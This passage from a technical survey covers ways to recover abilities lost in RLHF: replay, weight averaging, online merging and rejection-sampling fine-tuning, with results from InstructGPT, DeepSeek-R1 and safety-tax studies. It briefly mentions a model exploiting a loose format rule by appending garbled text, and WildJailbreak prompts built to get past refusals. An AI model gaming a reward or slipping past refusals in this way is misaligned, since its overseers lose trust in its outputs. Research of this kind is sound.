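Replay means continuing to train on the old data while the model learns the new behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues used it to repair the losses they had seen in InstructGPT after PPO. They called the method PPO-ptx, and it adds a pre-training term to the reinforcement learning objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

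The first term is the usual reward with its KL penalty. The second term rises when the policy gives a higher probability to *z*, a passage from GPT-3's original training data. For each small batch, the training program computes one update from the reward and another from the pre-training text, multiplies the second by the coefficient γ, which sets its weight, and applies the two together.

On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, γ had to be at least 20 to reverse the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. Larger values lowered the reward on held-out prompts, but human ratings hardly changed. Ouyang and colleagues chose a γ of 27.8 and a β of 0.02 for all three model sizes.

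These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples. The last column is the recovered share from the previous section, with GPT-3 as the original.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 1.01 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 0.74 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 0.76 |
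| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 1.91 |

F1 and BLEU measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer or translation. Replay recovered at least three quarters of most of these losses, and on HellaSwag the model trained with replay scored higher than GPT-3.

Replay helped much less on DROP when the prompt had no worked examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2, so replay recovered only 15% of the loss. A separate model trained with SFT alone scored 15.8, which suggests that SFT caused most of the loss. With worked examples, the same SFT model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's score with examples. The model therefore still had the skill after SFT but needed examples to use it, so adding pre-training text was the wrong repair.

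Replay also made the models less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest PPO model answered truthfully 75.5% of the time and the largest PPO-ptx model 71.2%. When the prompt also told the model to decline unless it was certain, the figures were 94.4% and 61.0%. At 1.3 billion parameters, with the plain question format, PPO scored 54.6% and PPO-ptx 29.7%, slightly below the 31.2% of a GPT-3 model of that size. The pre-training text probably restored some of the old model's tendencies along with its skills. Labellers' overall preferences barely reflected the difference, so a developer who uses replay should test separately for the behaviour that alignment was meant to improve.

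The extra compute was modest for a project of this size but large relative to the reinforcement learning itself. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pre-training examples for every answer the policy sampled, which doubled the training time. With four, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pre-training text. In preliminary runs with 32, the model seemed to get better human ratings, but training took several times as long.

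Replay worked better than the KL penalty, even when the penalty was very large. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 100 times the default, and DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, while the reward fell sharply. They got similar results whether the penalty measured movement from the SFT model or from GPT-3, so the choice of reference model does not explain the failure. A more likely reason is that the penalty acts only on the training prompts, whereas pre-training text covers a much wider range of skills.

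Even with replay, the losses returned with longer training. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the small model for twice as long, it scored higher than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 at first but slightly lower by the end. Replay and early stopping therefore work best together.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* reports less favourable results for replay. OpenLLaMA-3B's pre-training data is public, so the researchers could mix in up to 1.6 billion tokens of it, four times the 400 million tokens of preference data. Replay beat weight averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that the sample was too small to cover every skill. Even the largest sample was only about 0.13% of the full dataset's 1.2 trillion tokens.

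The comparison doesn't show how well replay can work. The researchers controlled its strength only through the amount of old data, whereas Ouyang and colleagues also gave that data a weight of 27.8. The training methods differ, so the two settings are hard to compare, but a heavier weight might have improved the result. The question has little practical importance for most developers, because the makers of many open models don't publish their pre-training data.

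### Averaging the old and new weights

The best of the simple repairs in the OpenLLaMA-3B experiment needs no further training. The developer takes the checkpoints from before and after preference training and mixes each pair of corresponding weights:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + a\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

If a weight was 0.20 before training and 0.30 after it, then *a* = 0.7 gives 0.27. Setting *a* to 0 restores the old model and setting it to 1 keeps the new one. The result is a single model of the usual size, so it costs no more to run. (Developers can merge several specialists' weights in a similar way, but for a different purpose.)

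Across values of *a*, averaging gave a better Pareto front than almost every other method, including early stopping, adapters, and penalties on changes to the weights or the output probabilities. It also beat a moving average of the weights kept during training. Averaging also gave a strong front for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO, with a separate preference model judging the answers.

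They recommend *a* = 0.2, which they report reduces the tax without lowering alignment. Under their formula this keeps 80% of the old weights, and it would be surprising if a 20% share of the new ones kept the whole alignment gain, so the number may refer to the share of old weights instead. A developer should try the whole range in steps of 0.1 or 0.2, which takes a few rounds of evaluation and no training. The developer should then plot any repair that takes more work against the whole curve, because a single averaged model may have used a poor value of *a*.

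Averaging weights can also adjust the balance between reliability and diversity. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) mixed the weights of two Qwen 2.5 7B models trained from the same SFT checkpoint with different reinforcement learning on code. This produced a smooth trade-off between success at the first attempt and success within 100 attempts. The result is encouraging for models that have lost diversity, but both models had been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment did not test averaging with a model from before that stage.

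### Averaging each layer differently

Averaging two models' weights can, surprisingly, produce a good model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* offers an explanation based on features, the patterns in the input that a model uses to make a decision. If two models do similar tasks but rely partly on different features, the averaged model can use both sets. Each feature sometimes misleads, but all of them are less likely to fail at once.

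The paper works this out for a simple classifier. If each model uses *n* features and they share *s* of them, then for the same task the averaged model is as accurate as a model with this many:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{2n^2}{n+s}$$

If the two models have 20 features each and share 10, the averaged model performs as well as a single model with about 27 features. If they share none, it performs as well as one with 40, and if they share all 20, averaging brings no gain. In this simplified setting, averaging neither helps nor harms when the two tasks have no classes in common.

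The early layers of a language model tend to represent basic properties of words that almost any task needs. Translation and polite conversation should therefore have more in common in the early layers than in the late ones, so averaging should help most there. The researchers tested this by dividing OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers into three parts and averaging one part at a time, keeping the preference-trained weights in the other two. Averaging the first eight layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. The same happened in models trained with PPO and DPO.

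This result is more useful than the theory, which describes a one-layer classifier with binary features. If averaging the early layers improves both scores, then preference training had changed those layers in ways that helped neither, and the developer can undo part of the change without lowering either score.

Heterogeneous model averaging builds on this by giving each part its own ratio. The developer chooses an overall average for *a*, such as 0.4, and has the preference-trained model answer the training prompts. The method samples about 2,000 of the model's 5,000 highest-scoring answers, then adjusts the three ratios to make those answers as probable as possible while keeping the average ratio at 0.4. It needs no examples of the skills at risk. By contrast, when the researchers used an older method, AdaMerging, to tune the ratios on reading comprehension, the model hardly kept its common-sense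 ability.

Separate ratios consistently improved on a single one for OpenLLaMA-3B. Dividing the model into six or nine parts instead of three worked slightly less well, because the extra freedom raised the reward at the expense of reading comprehension. On Zephyr-7B-β, a Mistral model trained with DPO, the method produced these changes:

| Test | Zephyr-7B-β | After layer-wise averaging |
|---|---|---|
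| Win rate against GPT-4 (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 8.10% | 9.32% |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 |
| Common sense (% correct) | 66.34 | 66.55 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 |

The gains are consistent but small. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so the rise in the win rate could be due to chance.

### Merging at every training step

Averaging does less well in the experiments by Lu and colleagues at Alibaba. They trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs and tested them on 12 benchmarks in seven categories, along with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Ordinary DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.8 to 1.2 points. The table shows how each repair changed the benchmark average and the AlpacaEval win rate, in that order, relative to ordinary DPO.

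| Repair | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted KL penalty | +0.4 / +0.02 | +0.1 / +0.08 | +1.0 / −1.02 |
| Low-rank adapters | −0.1 / −0.23 | +0.2 / −0.33 | +0.6 / −0.16 |
| Averaging once, after training | +0.2 / −0.96 | −0.2 / −1.65 | −1.2 / +0.02 |
| Merging at every step | +0.5 / +0.05 | +1.1 / +0.28 | +1.3 / +1.57 |

Preference training raised the AlpacaEval scores of both Qwen models, but averaging weights once after training brought the scores below where they started. On Llama, the merged model had a lower benchmark average than either of the models that went into it, so averaging two models' weights doesn't always give performance between theirs.

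These results differ from the OpenLLaMA-3B results partly because there was little tax to repair. DPO left the benchmark average unchanged on the smallest model and raised it on the other two, with losses only in some categories, such as reading comprehension on the 1.8-billion-parameter model. If a model hasn't lost an ability, averaging has nothing to recover but can still weaken the alignment. Developers should therefore confirm a loss before averaging.

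Lu and colleagues' own method, online merging, mixes in the effect of SFT throughout preference training. At each step, the optimiser (the algorithm that changes the weights) proposes an update Δ. The method combines this with the total change that SFT had made to the pre-trained model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (1-w)\,F(\Delta_t) + w\,F(\theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_{\text{pre-trained}})$$

In the version that did best overall, *F* keeps a random fraction of the numbers and sets the rest to zero. The weight *w* controls how strongly training continues in the direction that SFT took. Preference training continues after each merge, so the policy can adapt to the merge, which it can't do when the only merge comes at the end.

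Experiments with less frequent merging support this reasoning. As Lu and colleagues increased the interval between merges from 5 steps to 200, the MT-Bench score dropped towards that of ordinary DPO, while the benchmark average declined less. Frequent merging seems to matter more for the alignment gain than for preventing forgetting. Online merging also made training more tolerant of a weak KL penalty. A β of 0.001 had lowered Qwen1.5-7B's MT-Bench score to 6.25, but a variant of online merging kept the score above 6.9 at the same β.

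It is less clear how much the merging itself contributes. The best value of *w* on the smallest model was 0.0000005, so over 1,000 steps the formula adds at most 0.05% of the SFT change. Randomly discarding part of each update may account for some of the benefit. A related method that discards updates without merging gained less on the smallest model and on Llama, which suggests that merging helps. But many of the differences are under half a point, and confirming them would require repeated training runs.

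The improvement was also uneven. On Llama, almost all of the 1.3-point average gain came from agent tasks and from a test for unwanted switching between languages. The average change across mathematics, code, instruction-following, reading and knowledge was about zero, and code scores fell by 1.3 points.

Online merging did not help with every form of preference training. With KTO, an alternative to DPO, it improved both the benchmarks and MT-Bench on Qwen1.5-7B. With IPO, another alternative, MT-Bench rose but the benchmark average fell from 58.1 to 57.0 or 57.3, depending on the variant. The method also has to keep the parameter changes from SFT in memory, which takes about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters at the usual 16-bit precision. It doesn't work with low-rank adapters, which some developers rely on to save memory, unless the SFT stage used them too.

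## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

When a model still has a skill but uses it less reliably, so that a problem it once solved at the first attempt now takes several, its occasional successes can serve as training data. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (also called RFT, RSF or best-of-n fine-tuning), the developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps those that pass a filter, and runs SFT on them. The repairs in the previous section, which limit how far training moves the model or bring back old weights and data, do not target this loss of reliability.

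*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer. After reinforcement learning on reasoning, the model went through rejection-sampling fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, followed by the last stage of preference training. The results therefore show how the technique works, but they don't test it as a way to repair the effects of preference training.

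### Choosing prompts and sampling answers

The prompts should come from the domains where testing showed a loss, without overlapping with the tests. Guo and colleagues took their maths prompts only from competitions held before 2023, and filtered out text that shared a run of ten words with an evaluation question or its solution. They acknowledge that this filter can't catch a paraphrased question.

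Open-ended questions are safer than multiple-choice ones. If a model knows the answer to 2% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, it will pick the right option 26.5% of the time, but only about one in 13 of those correct picks reflects knowledge. The other twelve would train the model on reasoning that reached the right letter by luck.

The number of samples matters most for hard prompts. If the model solves a prompt with probability *p*, the chance that *k* samples include at least one correct answer is

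$$P(\text{at least one correct}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With *k* = 8 samples per prompt, the probability of getting at least one correct answer is 94% for a prompt that the model solves 30% of the time, and 15% for one that it solves 2% of the time. Raising *k* to 64 increases the probability for the harder prompt to 73%.

More samples don't correct the balance between the two prompts, however. With eight samples, the easy prompt yields 2.4 correct answers on average and the hard one 0.16, a ratio of 15 to 1. With 64 samples both numbers are eight times as large and the ratio is the same. If the developer keeps every correct answer, most of the training will go to problems that the model already solves fairly often. A cap on the number kept per prompt reduces the imbalance, but only if there are enough samples:

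| Samples per prompt | Easy to hard, all correct answers kept | At most four kept | At most one kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 64 | 15 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

A cap of one solution per problem gives the most even data, while a cap of four preserves more than one way of solving each problem, which helps protect the model's diversity. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, offer some support for using a higher proportion of hard problems. They trained a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on mathematics. A model could solve 67.6% of the problems in their data within about 4,000 tokens, and they concluded that keeping this natural mix wasted computation and stalled learning.

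Taking 64 samples of every prompt is also wasteful, because the easy prompt takes only 3.3 on average to get a correct answer. If the developer stops at the first correct answer or after 64 attempts, the hard prompt takes 36 samples on average. A set with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts like these would need about 20 samples per prompt instead of 64.

The developer must also decide which checkpoint to sample from. The preference-trained model is the natural choice because its answers already have the tone and caution the developer wants. But if it solves a problem 2% of the time and the checkpoint from before preference training solves it 30% of the time, the older checkpoint needs far fewer samples to produce a correct answer. Training on the older checkpoint's answers may bring back habits that preference training was meant to remove, so the filter has to be stricter.

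### Filtering the answers

Correctness comes first, and errors in checking it do more harm on hard prompts. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. About 2% of the accepted answers will be wrong on the prompt the model solves 30% of the time, but a third will be wrong on the prompt it solves 2% of the time. Before raising *k* to reach harder problems, a developer should therefore check that the checker is strict enough for them.

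To check code in an earlier stage of their training, Guo and colleagues collected 7,655 problems from two competition sites that don't publish their tests, and had a model write programs that generate candidate tests. They used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then selected the ones that incorrect submissions failed. For reasoning questions that no simple rule could mark, they asked DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, to judge the new answer against the reference answer.

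A correct answer can still be bad training data. The same team discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, because the model's output was sometimes chaotic and hard to read. The filter should also check any text after the answer. In one of their reinforcement learning runs, Tang and colleagues found that a loose format rule let the model append endless garbled text there. A filter that checked only the answer could pass such a sample, and SFT would then train the model to produce similar text. If the goal is to repair an alignment tax, the developer should also drop correct answers that fail the alignment tests.

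### Mixing, training and stopping

If all the samples come from the damaged domain, fine-tuning can harm performance in other domains, so the developer adds general data. Guo and colleagues used about 600,000 samples of reasoning and 200,000 others, on subjects such as writing, factual questions and translation. General samples made up 22% of the total but averaged 1,420 tokens, against 6,094 for maths and 7,436 for code, so they supplied only 6% of the tokens. Many training programs average the loss over tokens, and a developer who uses one should set the data mix by token count.

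A developer repairing a model can easily get general data by sampling the preference-trained model's own answers to everyday and sensitive requests. These answers already show the behaviour the developer wants to keep, so training on them should change the model little.

Three checkpoints are reasonable starting points for this fine-tuning. The preference-trained model needs the fewest samples and starts with its alignment intact, but it keeps any damage from preference training that the samples don't repair. The SFT model from before preference training doesn't have that damage, but it also lacks the alignment, which must then come from the samples or another round of preference training. The pre-trained model doesn't have the damage either, but it hasn't learned to behave as an assistant, so it needs a far larger and broader dataset.

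Training should stop early, usually after one or two passes over the data if the model is already aligned. More passes are not worthwhile once the damaged skill stops improving, or once alignment or another skill starts to decline.

### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the raw model behind DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Guo and colleagues first trained it with GRPO and verifiable rewards alone. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. They then built R1 in four stages:

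1. **Cold start.** They sampled answers from R1-Zero to thousands of prompts, kept the correct and readable ones, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. They fine-tuned the raw model on the result.
2. **Reasoning.** They applied GRPO with verifiable rewards and an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. **Rejection sampling.** They sampled answers from the stage 2 model, filtered them, added the general data and ran SFT.
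4. **Final reinforcement learning.** They trained on verifiable rewards, with preference rewards added towards the end.

The revised version of the paper gives scores after each stage:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths, %) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science, %) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
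| Codeforces (competition code, rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical coding, %) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval (obeying instructions, %) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, %) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, %) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval (knowledge in Chinese, %) | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
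| DROP (reading, F1) | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |

The change from stage 2 to stage 3 shows the combined effect of rejection sampling and the general data. Scores rose on 13 of the 20 benchmarks in the full results and fell on 7. The AIME score rose by 4.1 points, but that is only about one problem in 30. The largest gains were in practical coding, instruction-following and AlpacaEval, where the general data or the added software engineering data could help directly. Guo and colleagues credit those two sources for the gains on Aider-Polyglot and AlpacaEval.

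The losses were in factual knowledge and reading. After stage 3 the model scored 24.9% on SimpleQA and 86.4% on C-Eval, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's 24.9% and 86.5%. Part of the general data came from DeepSeek-V3's own SFT dataset, so the new model may have picked up V3's way of answering factual questions, including its weaknesses. During the final reinforcement learning, the C-Eval score returned almost to its stage 2 level and the SimpleQA score rose slightly above its stage 2 level. That suggests the model hadn't lost the knowledge itself, and that a developer should check the source of the general data as carefully as the filtered samples.

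In both stage 1 and stage 3, the team trained on filtered answers from a model that had been through reinforcement learning. With a few thousand samples, the stage 1 model scored 59.0% on AIME, far below the 77.9% of R1-Zero, which had supplied the answers. With about 600,000 reasoning samples, the stage 3 model slightly outperformed the model that had supplied its answers. The paper attributes the stage 1 model's lower score to the small size of its dataset, though the rewriting by DeepSeek-V3 may also have contributed.

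The finished R1 did not recover all of R1-Zero's ability. R1-Zero still had the best score on GPQA, 4.3 points above R1, and on the Chinese olympiad CNMO 2024, where it scored 88.1% against R1's 78.8%. These gaps may be partly due to making the reasoning readable. In the team's separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward for keeping to one language left maths scores about the same and lowered code scores slightly.

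The reward used in the last stage then brought its own alignment tax, despite the good samples in stage 3. Accuracy on a Chinese version of SimpleQA fell from 66.9% to 63.7%. The first version of the paper attributes R1's weak result there mainly to refusals learned from safety training, and estimates that the model could have scored over 70% without that training.

Sampling used a small part of the compute. Creating the SFT data took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 to train R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1.

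### Which checkpoint DeepSeek retrained

According to both versions of the paper, the team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, the raw model, on the 800,000 samples in stage 3. The first version states that the team collected the data with the reinforcement learning checkpoint and fine-tuned for two epochs. The revised version gives two to three epochs for both this stage and the cold start. Some secondary accounts instead name the stage 2 checkpoint as the model that was fine-tuned, which would make stage 3 a continuation of the same training run.

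The team therefore used the stage 2 model only to generate answers and did not reuse its weights. Because the new model started from a clean base, side effects of reinforcement learning could reach it only through those answers, which the team could filter. If the stage 2 model sometimes switched language in the middle of a solution, the team could remove those solutions, but it could not have removed the habit from the model's weights in the same way.

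Useful behaviour also carries over to the retrained model only through the samples. Most of the 800,000 samples were single exchanges, which Guo and colleagues warn may limit R1 in longer conversations. In the first version of the paper, they also acknowledge that R1 fell short of DeepSeek-V3 in calling functions, multi-turn conversation, complex role-play and producing JSON, a structured data format. The reinforcement learning stages may also have contributed to these weaknesses, but a developer who retrains a clean base needs a test for every ability the old model had, including those that nobody thought to put in the data.

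### Later pipelines

Ring-Zero used the same method in 2026 to solve a different problem. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues' model reasoned at needless length, using more and more tokens even on simple questions it already answered correctly. Training had also become unstable. Large systems often generate answers with one program and compute weight updates with another, and small rounding differences between the two accumulate over long answers.

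For each question, the team sampled several answers from the trained model and kept the shortest correct one. They asked the model to mark any redundant passages in it and cut those out. They then fine-tuned the original raw model on the shortened answers for three epochs. Accuracy rose on all seven maths benchmarks, by 3.2 to 5.2 points:

| Benchmark | After first reinforcement learning (%) | After retraining the raw model (%) |
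|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 76.7 | 81.9 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 75.8 | 79.9 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 66.2 | 71.2 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 59.3 | 63.8 |

Choosing the shortest answer evidently didn't reduce accuracy, even though many models depend on writing out their steps, probably because the original answers contained so much repetition. A further round of reinforcement learning, with the bias towards long answers removed, raised the AIME 2026 score to 92.5%. The retrained model was therefore both an improvement and a good starting point for more training.

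The experiment doesn't measure alignment, because every benchmark is a maths test and the pipeline used no human preference data. It also can't show how much the clean base contributed, because both the weights and the training data changed between the stages it compares. DeepSeek-R1's scores have the same limitation.

Tencent extended this sequence beyond text in a model for controlling robots. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) lists two stages of GRPO, one to elicit reasoning and one with specialised rewards, followed by rejection-sampling fine-tuning to build the reasoning into the model. The fine-tuning comes at the end of training, so no later stage of reinforcement learning could undo its effects or make up for any losses it causes.

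### Why a model's own answers disturb it less

A developer could skip the sampling and train on correct solutions from a textbook or another model. These may teach the damaged skill just as well, but they tend to weaken other skills more than the model's own samples do.

*RL's Razor* tested this with Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on chemistry questions. Its researchers compared four training methods, which differ in who wrote the answers and in whether the model also learns from wrong ones:

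| Source of the answers | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | Sampling and keeping the correct answers | GRPO |
| Outside sources | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

They then checked six benchmarks unrelated to chemistry, including MMLU and HumanEval. Training only on the model's own correct answers gave similar results to GRPO, and SimPO gave similar results to ordinary SFT. At the same chemistry accuracy, both methods that used the model's own answers had changed the model less and preserved more of its earlier ability. Learning from mistakes made little difference, which favours rejection sampling because it discards them.

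The reason is easiest to see in the probabilities. Suppose that a model gives one correct solution a probability of 20%, another 10%, and wrong answers the remaining 70%. Filtering removes the wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in the same proportion, at 67% and 33%. *RL's Razor* proves that, among all policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. Its size depends only on the share of answers that passed the filter:

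$$D_{KL}(\text{filtered} \,\|\, \text{original}) = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

For *p* = 30% this is 1.2. Suppose the developer instead trains the model on a textbook solution that the model would have written once in a thousand attempts. If the model learns to give that solution every time, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. Both policies answer the question correctly, but the second has moved almost six times as far.

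Under the formula, harder prompts and extra filters also require a larger shift. A prompt that the model solves 2% of the time requires a shift of 3.9. If only half of the correct answers are readable, requiring readability adds 0.7 to the shift, however hard the prompt is.

A toy experiment in the same paper separates the choice of answers from the training algorithm. The researchers trained a small network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd. Any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even one, so many sets of labels were equally valid. SFT on an arbitrary valid set made the network forget much more about clothing than reinforcement learning did. But when the researchers calculated the valid labels closest to the network's existing predictions and used those for SFT, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.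 By the result above, filtering the network's own predictions should produce labels of this kind.

In another check, SFT on answers generated by a model that had been through reinforcement learning gave the same balance between learning and forgetting as the reinforcement learning itself. This supports retraining a clean base model on such answers. However, the link between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker in language models, where a fitted curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% in the toy task. The language models also had only 3 billion parameters.

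However, *Retaining by Doing* found that answers sampled only once, from the starting model, did not protect old skills enough. The method in *RL's Razor* drew fresh answers throughout training. Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws them once, and the formula above assumes an unlimited supply of samples. With a handful of fixed answers, prolonged SFT makes those exact texts more probable, including their accidental wording. If a solution has 500 tokens and the model gave each a probability of 80%, the whole text had a probability of about e^−112. A model that memorised it completely would have moved by 112 on that prompt instead of 1.2. No sensible training run goes that far, but the risk of memorisation is a reason to prefer several short rounds with new samples to many passes over the old ones.

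Outside answers can still be worth their cost when the model needs a skill that it has never had. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* compares two ways of teaching reasoning to Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model. After SFT on R1's samples it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning took it only to 47.0%. The comparison covers maths, science and code, so it leaves open what else the model forgot. (Fine-tuning on samples from several specialists relies on the same kind of transfer.)

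### The same method with a preference filter

Rejection sampling does not inherently restore a model's abilities. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, sampling 32 answers and training on the one that a reward model scored highest caused the tax. Rejection sampling used to repair lost abilities follows the same steps, but filters the answers differently.

The size of the shift can be the same too. If the developer keeps the best of *n* answers by some score, and no two answers tie, the KL divergence from the original policy is

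$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Keeping the best of 8 answers produces a divergence of 1.2, the same as keeping only the correct answers to a prompt that the model solves 30% of the time. If divergence predicts forgetting, the two filters should do similar damage to unrelated skills, but the correctness filter makes the model solve the problem more often, while the preference filter makes it give answers that people like more. Keeping the best of 32 produces a divergence of 2.5, and the experiment repeated the procedure for ten rounds.

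A preference score can still be useful in a repair if the developer first filters for correct answers, then uses the score to choose among them. Ring-Zero similarly filters for correctness first, then selects the shortest answer. The second filter adds to the shift, so it should be mild, and the developer should check that it doesn't always select the same style of solution.

### Where the method fails

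The developer can only keep answers that the model produces, so a problem that the model fails in all 64 attempts contributes nothing. Tang and colleagues observed a related limit during reinforcement learning. The share of problems that their model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy at the first attempt kept rising. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also mostly improves first-attempt accuracy. If preference training has left the model unable to perform a skill even with many attempts, samples from the older checkpoint, replay or weight averaging are better choices.

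Without the filter, the method has no benefit. If the developer keeps every answer, the training data has the same mixture of right and wrong answers that the model already produces, so on average the model learns nothing new from it. On a prompt that the model solves 2% of the time, 98% of the examples will be wrong. A weak filter is only somewhat better, as the example of the checker with a 1% error rate showed.

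A successful repair can also reduce the range of approaches the model uses. In Karouzos and colleagues' measurements of Olmo 3, SFT removed more diversity than any other stage, and a filter that keeps one answer per prompt gives the model fewer examples of alternative approaches. Suppose the model used to solve a type of problem by algebra in most attempts and by drawing a diagram in a few. If the developer always keeps the shortest solution, the diagrams may disappear from the training data, and the model may then fail on problems that only a diagram would have solved. First-attempt accuracy can rise while this happens. Developers can detect the loss by measuring, before and after the repair, how often at least one of many attempts succeeds on problems not used in the fine-tuning.

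## The order of stages, and keeping alignment through a second one

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds a stage to a model's training, and any added stage can undo part of an earlier one. Safety training and reasoning training can each weaken the effects of the other, so the developer has to choose which stage comes last and then preserve the effects of the earlier one.

### Safety training last

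In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built from a Qwen chat model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, using either the DirectRefusal or the SafeChain dataset. DirectRefusal, which they created, has the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, while the responses in SafeChain contain long reasoning.

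The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH500 (500 competition maths problems). The harmful score is the share of 1,000 unseen harmful questions for which an automatic judge classed the model's answer as harmful.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After safety training on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
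| After safety training on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised accuracy by 23 points and more than tripled the harmful score. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model each lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. Training on SafeChain had less consistent effects. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point (two of 198 questions), and its harmful score fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points and became no safer, with its harmful score rising slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

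Huang and colleagues suggested that the DeepSeek model lost so little because the SafeChain responses, written by a larger DeepSeek-R1 model, resembled its own text. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked the model being trained to put the reasoning and answer in each safety example into its own words. They kept the original text if the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. They then trained s1.1-7B, a smaller model of the same family, on either the original or the rewritten version of three datasets with about 1,000 examples each. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

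| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording (%) | Reasoning, rewritten (%) | Recovered share | Safe responses, original (%) | Safe responses, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 0.77 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 0.20 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 0.58 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

On s1.1-32B, training on DirectRefusal lowered average reasoning accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0%, and rewriting the data brought it back to 60.1%. But rewriting also lowered the rate of safe responses from 91.6% to 82.0% on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals.

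The rewritten examples still taught the model to refuse the same questions, so much of the loss must have come from how the examples were written. In a further test with 600 examples, Xie and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as they increased the share of rewritten examples from none to all. The model's solutions to maths problems also became more like those it had written before safety training. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that a model forgets less when it learns from answers it could have produced itself.

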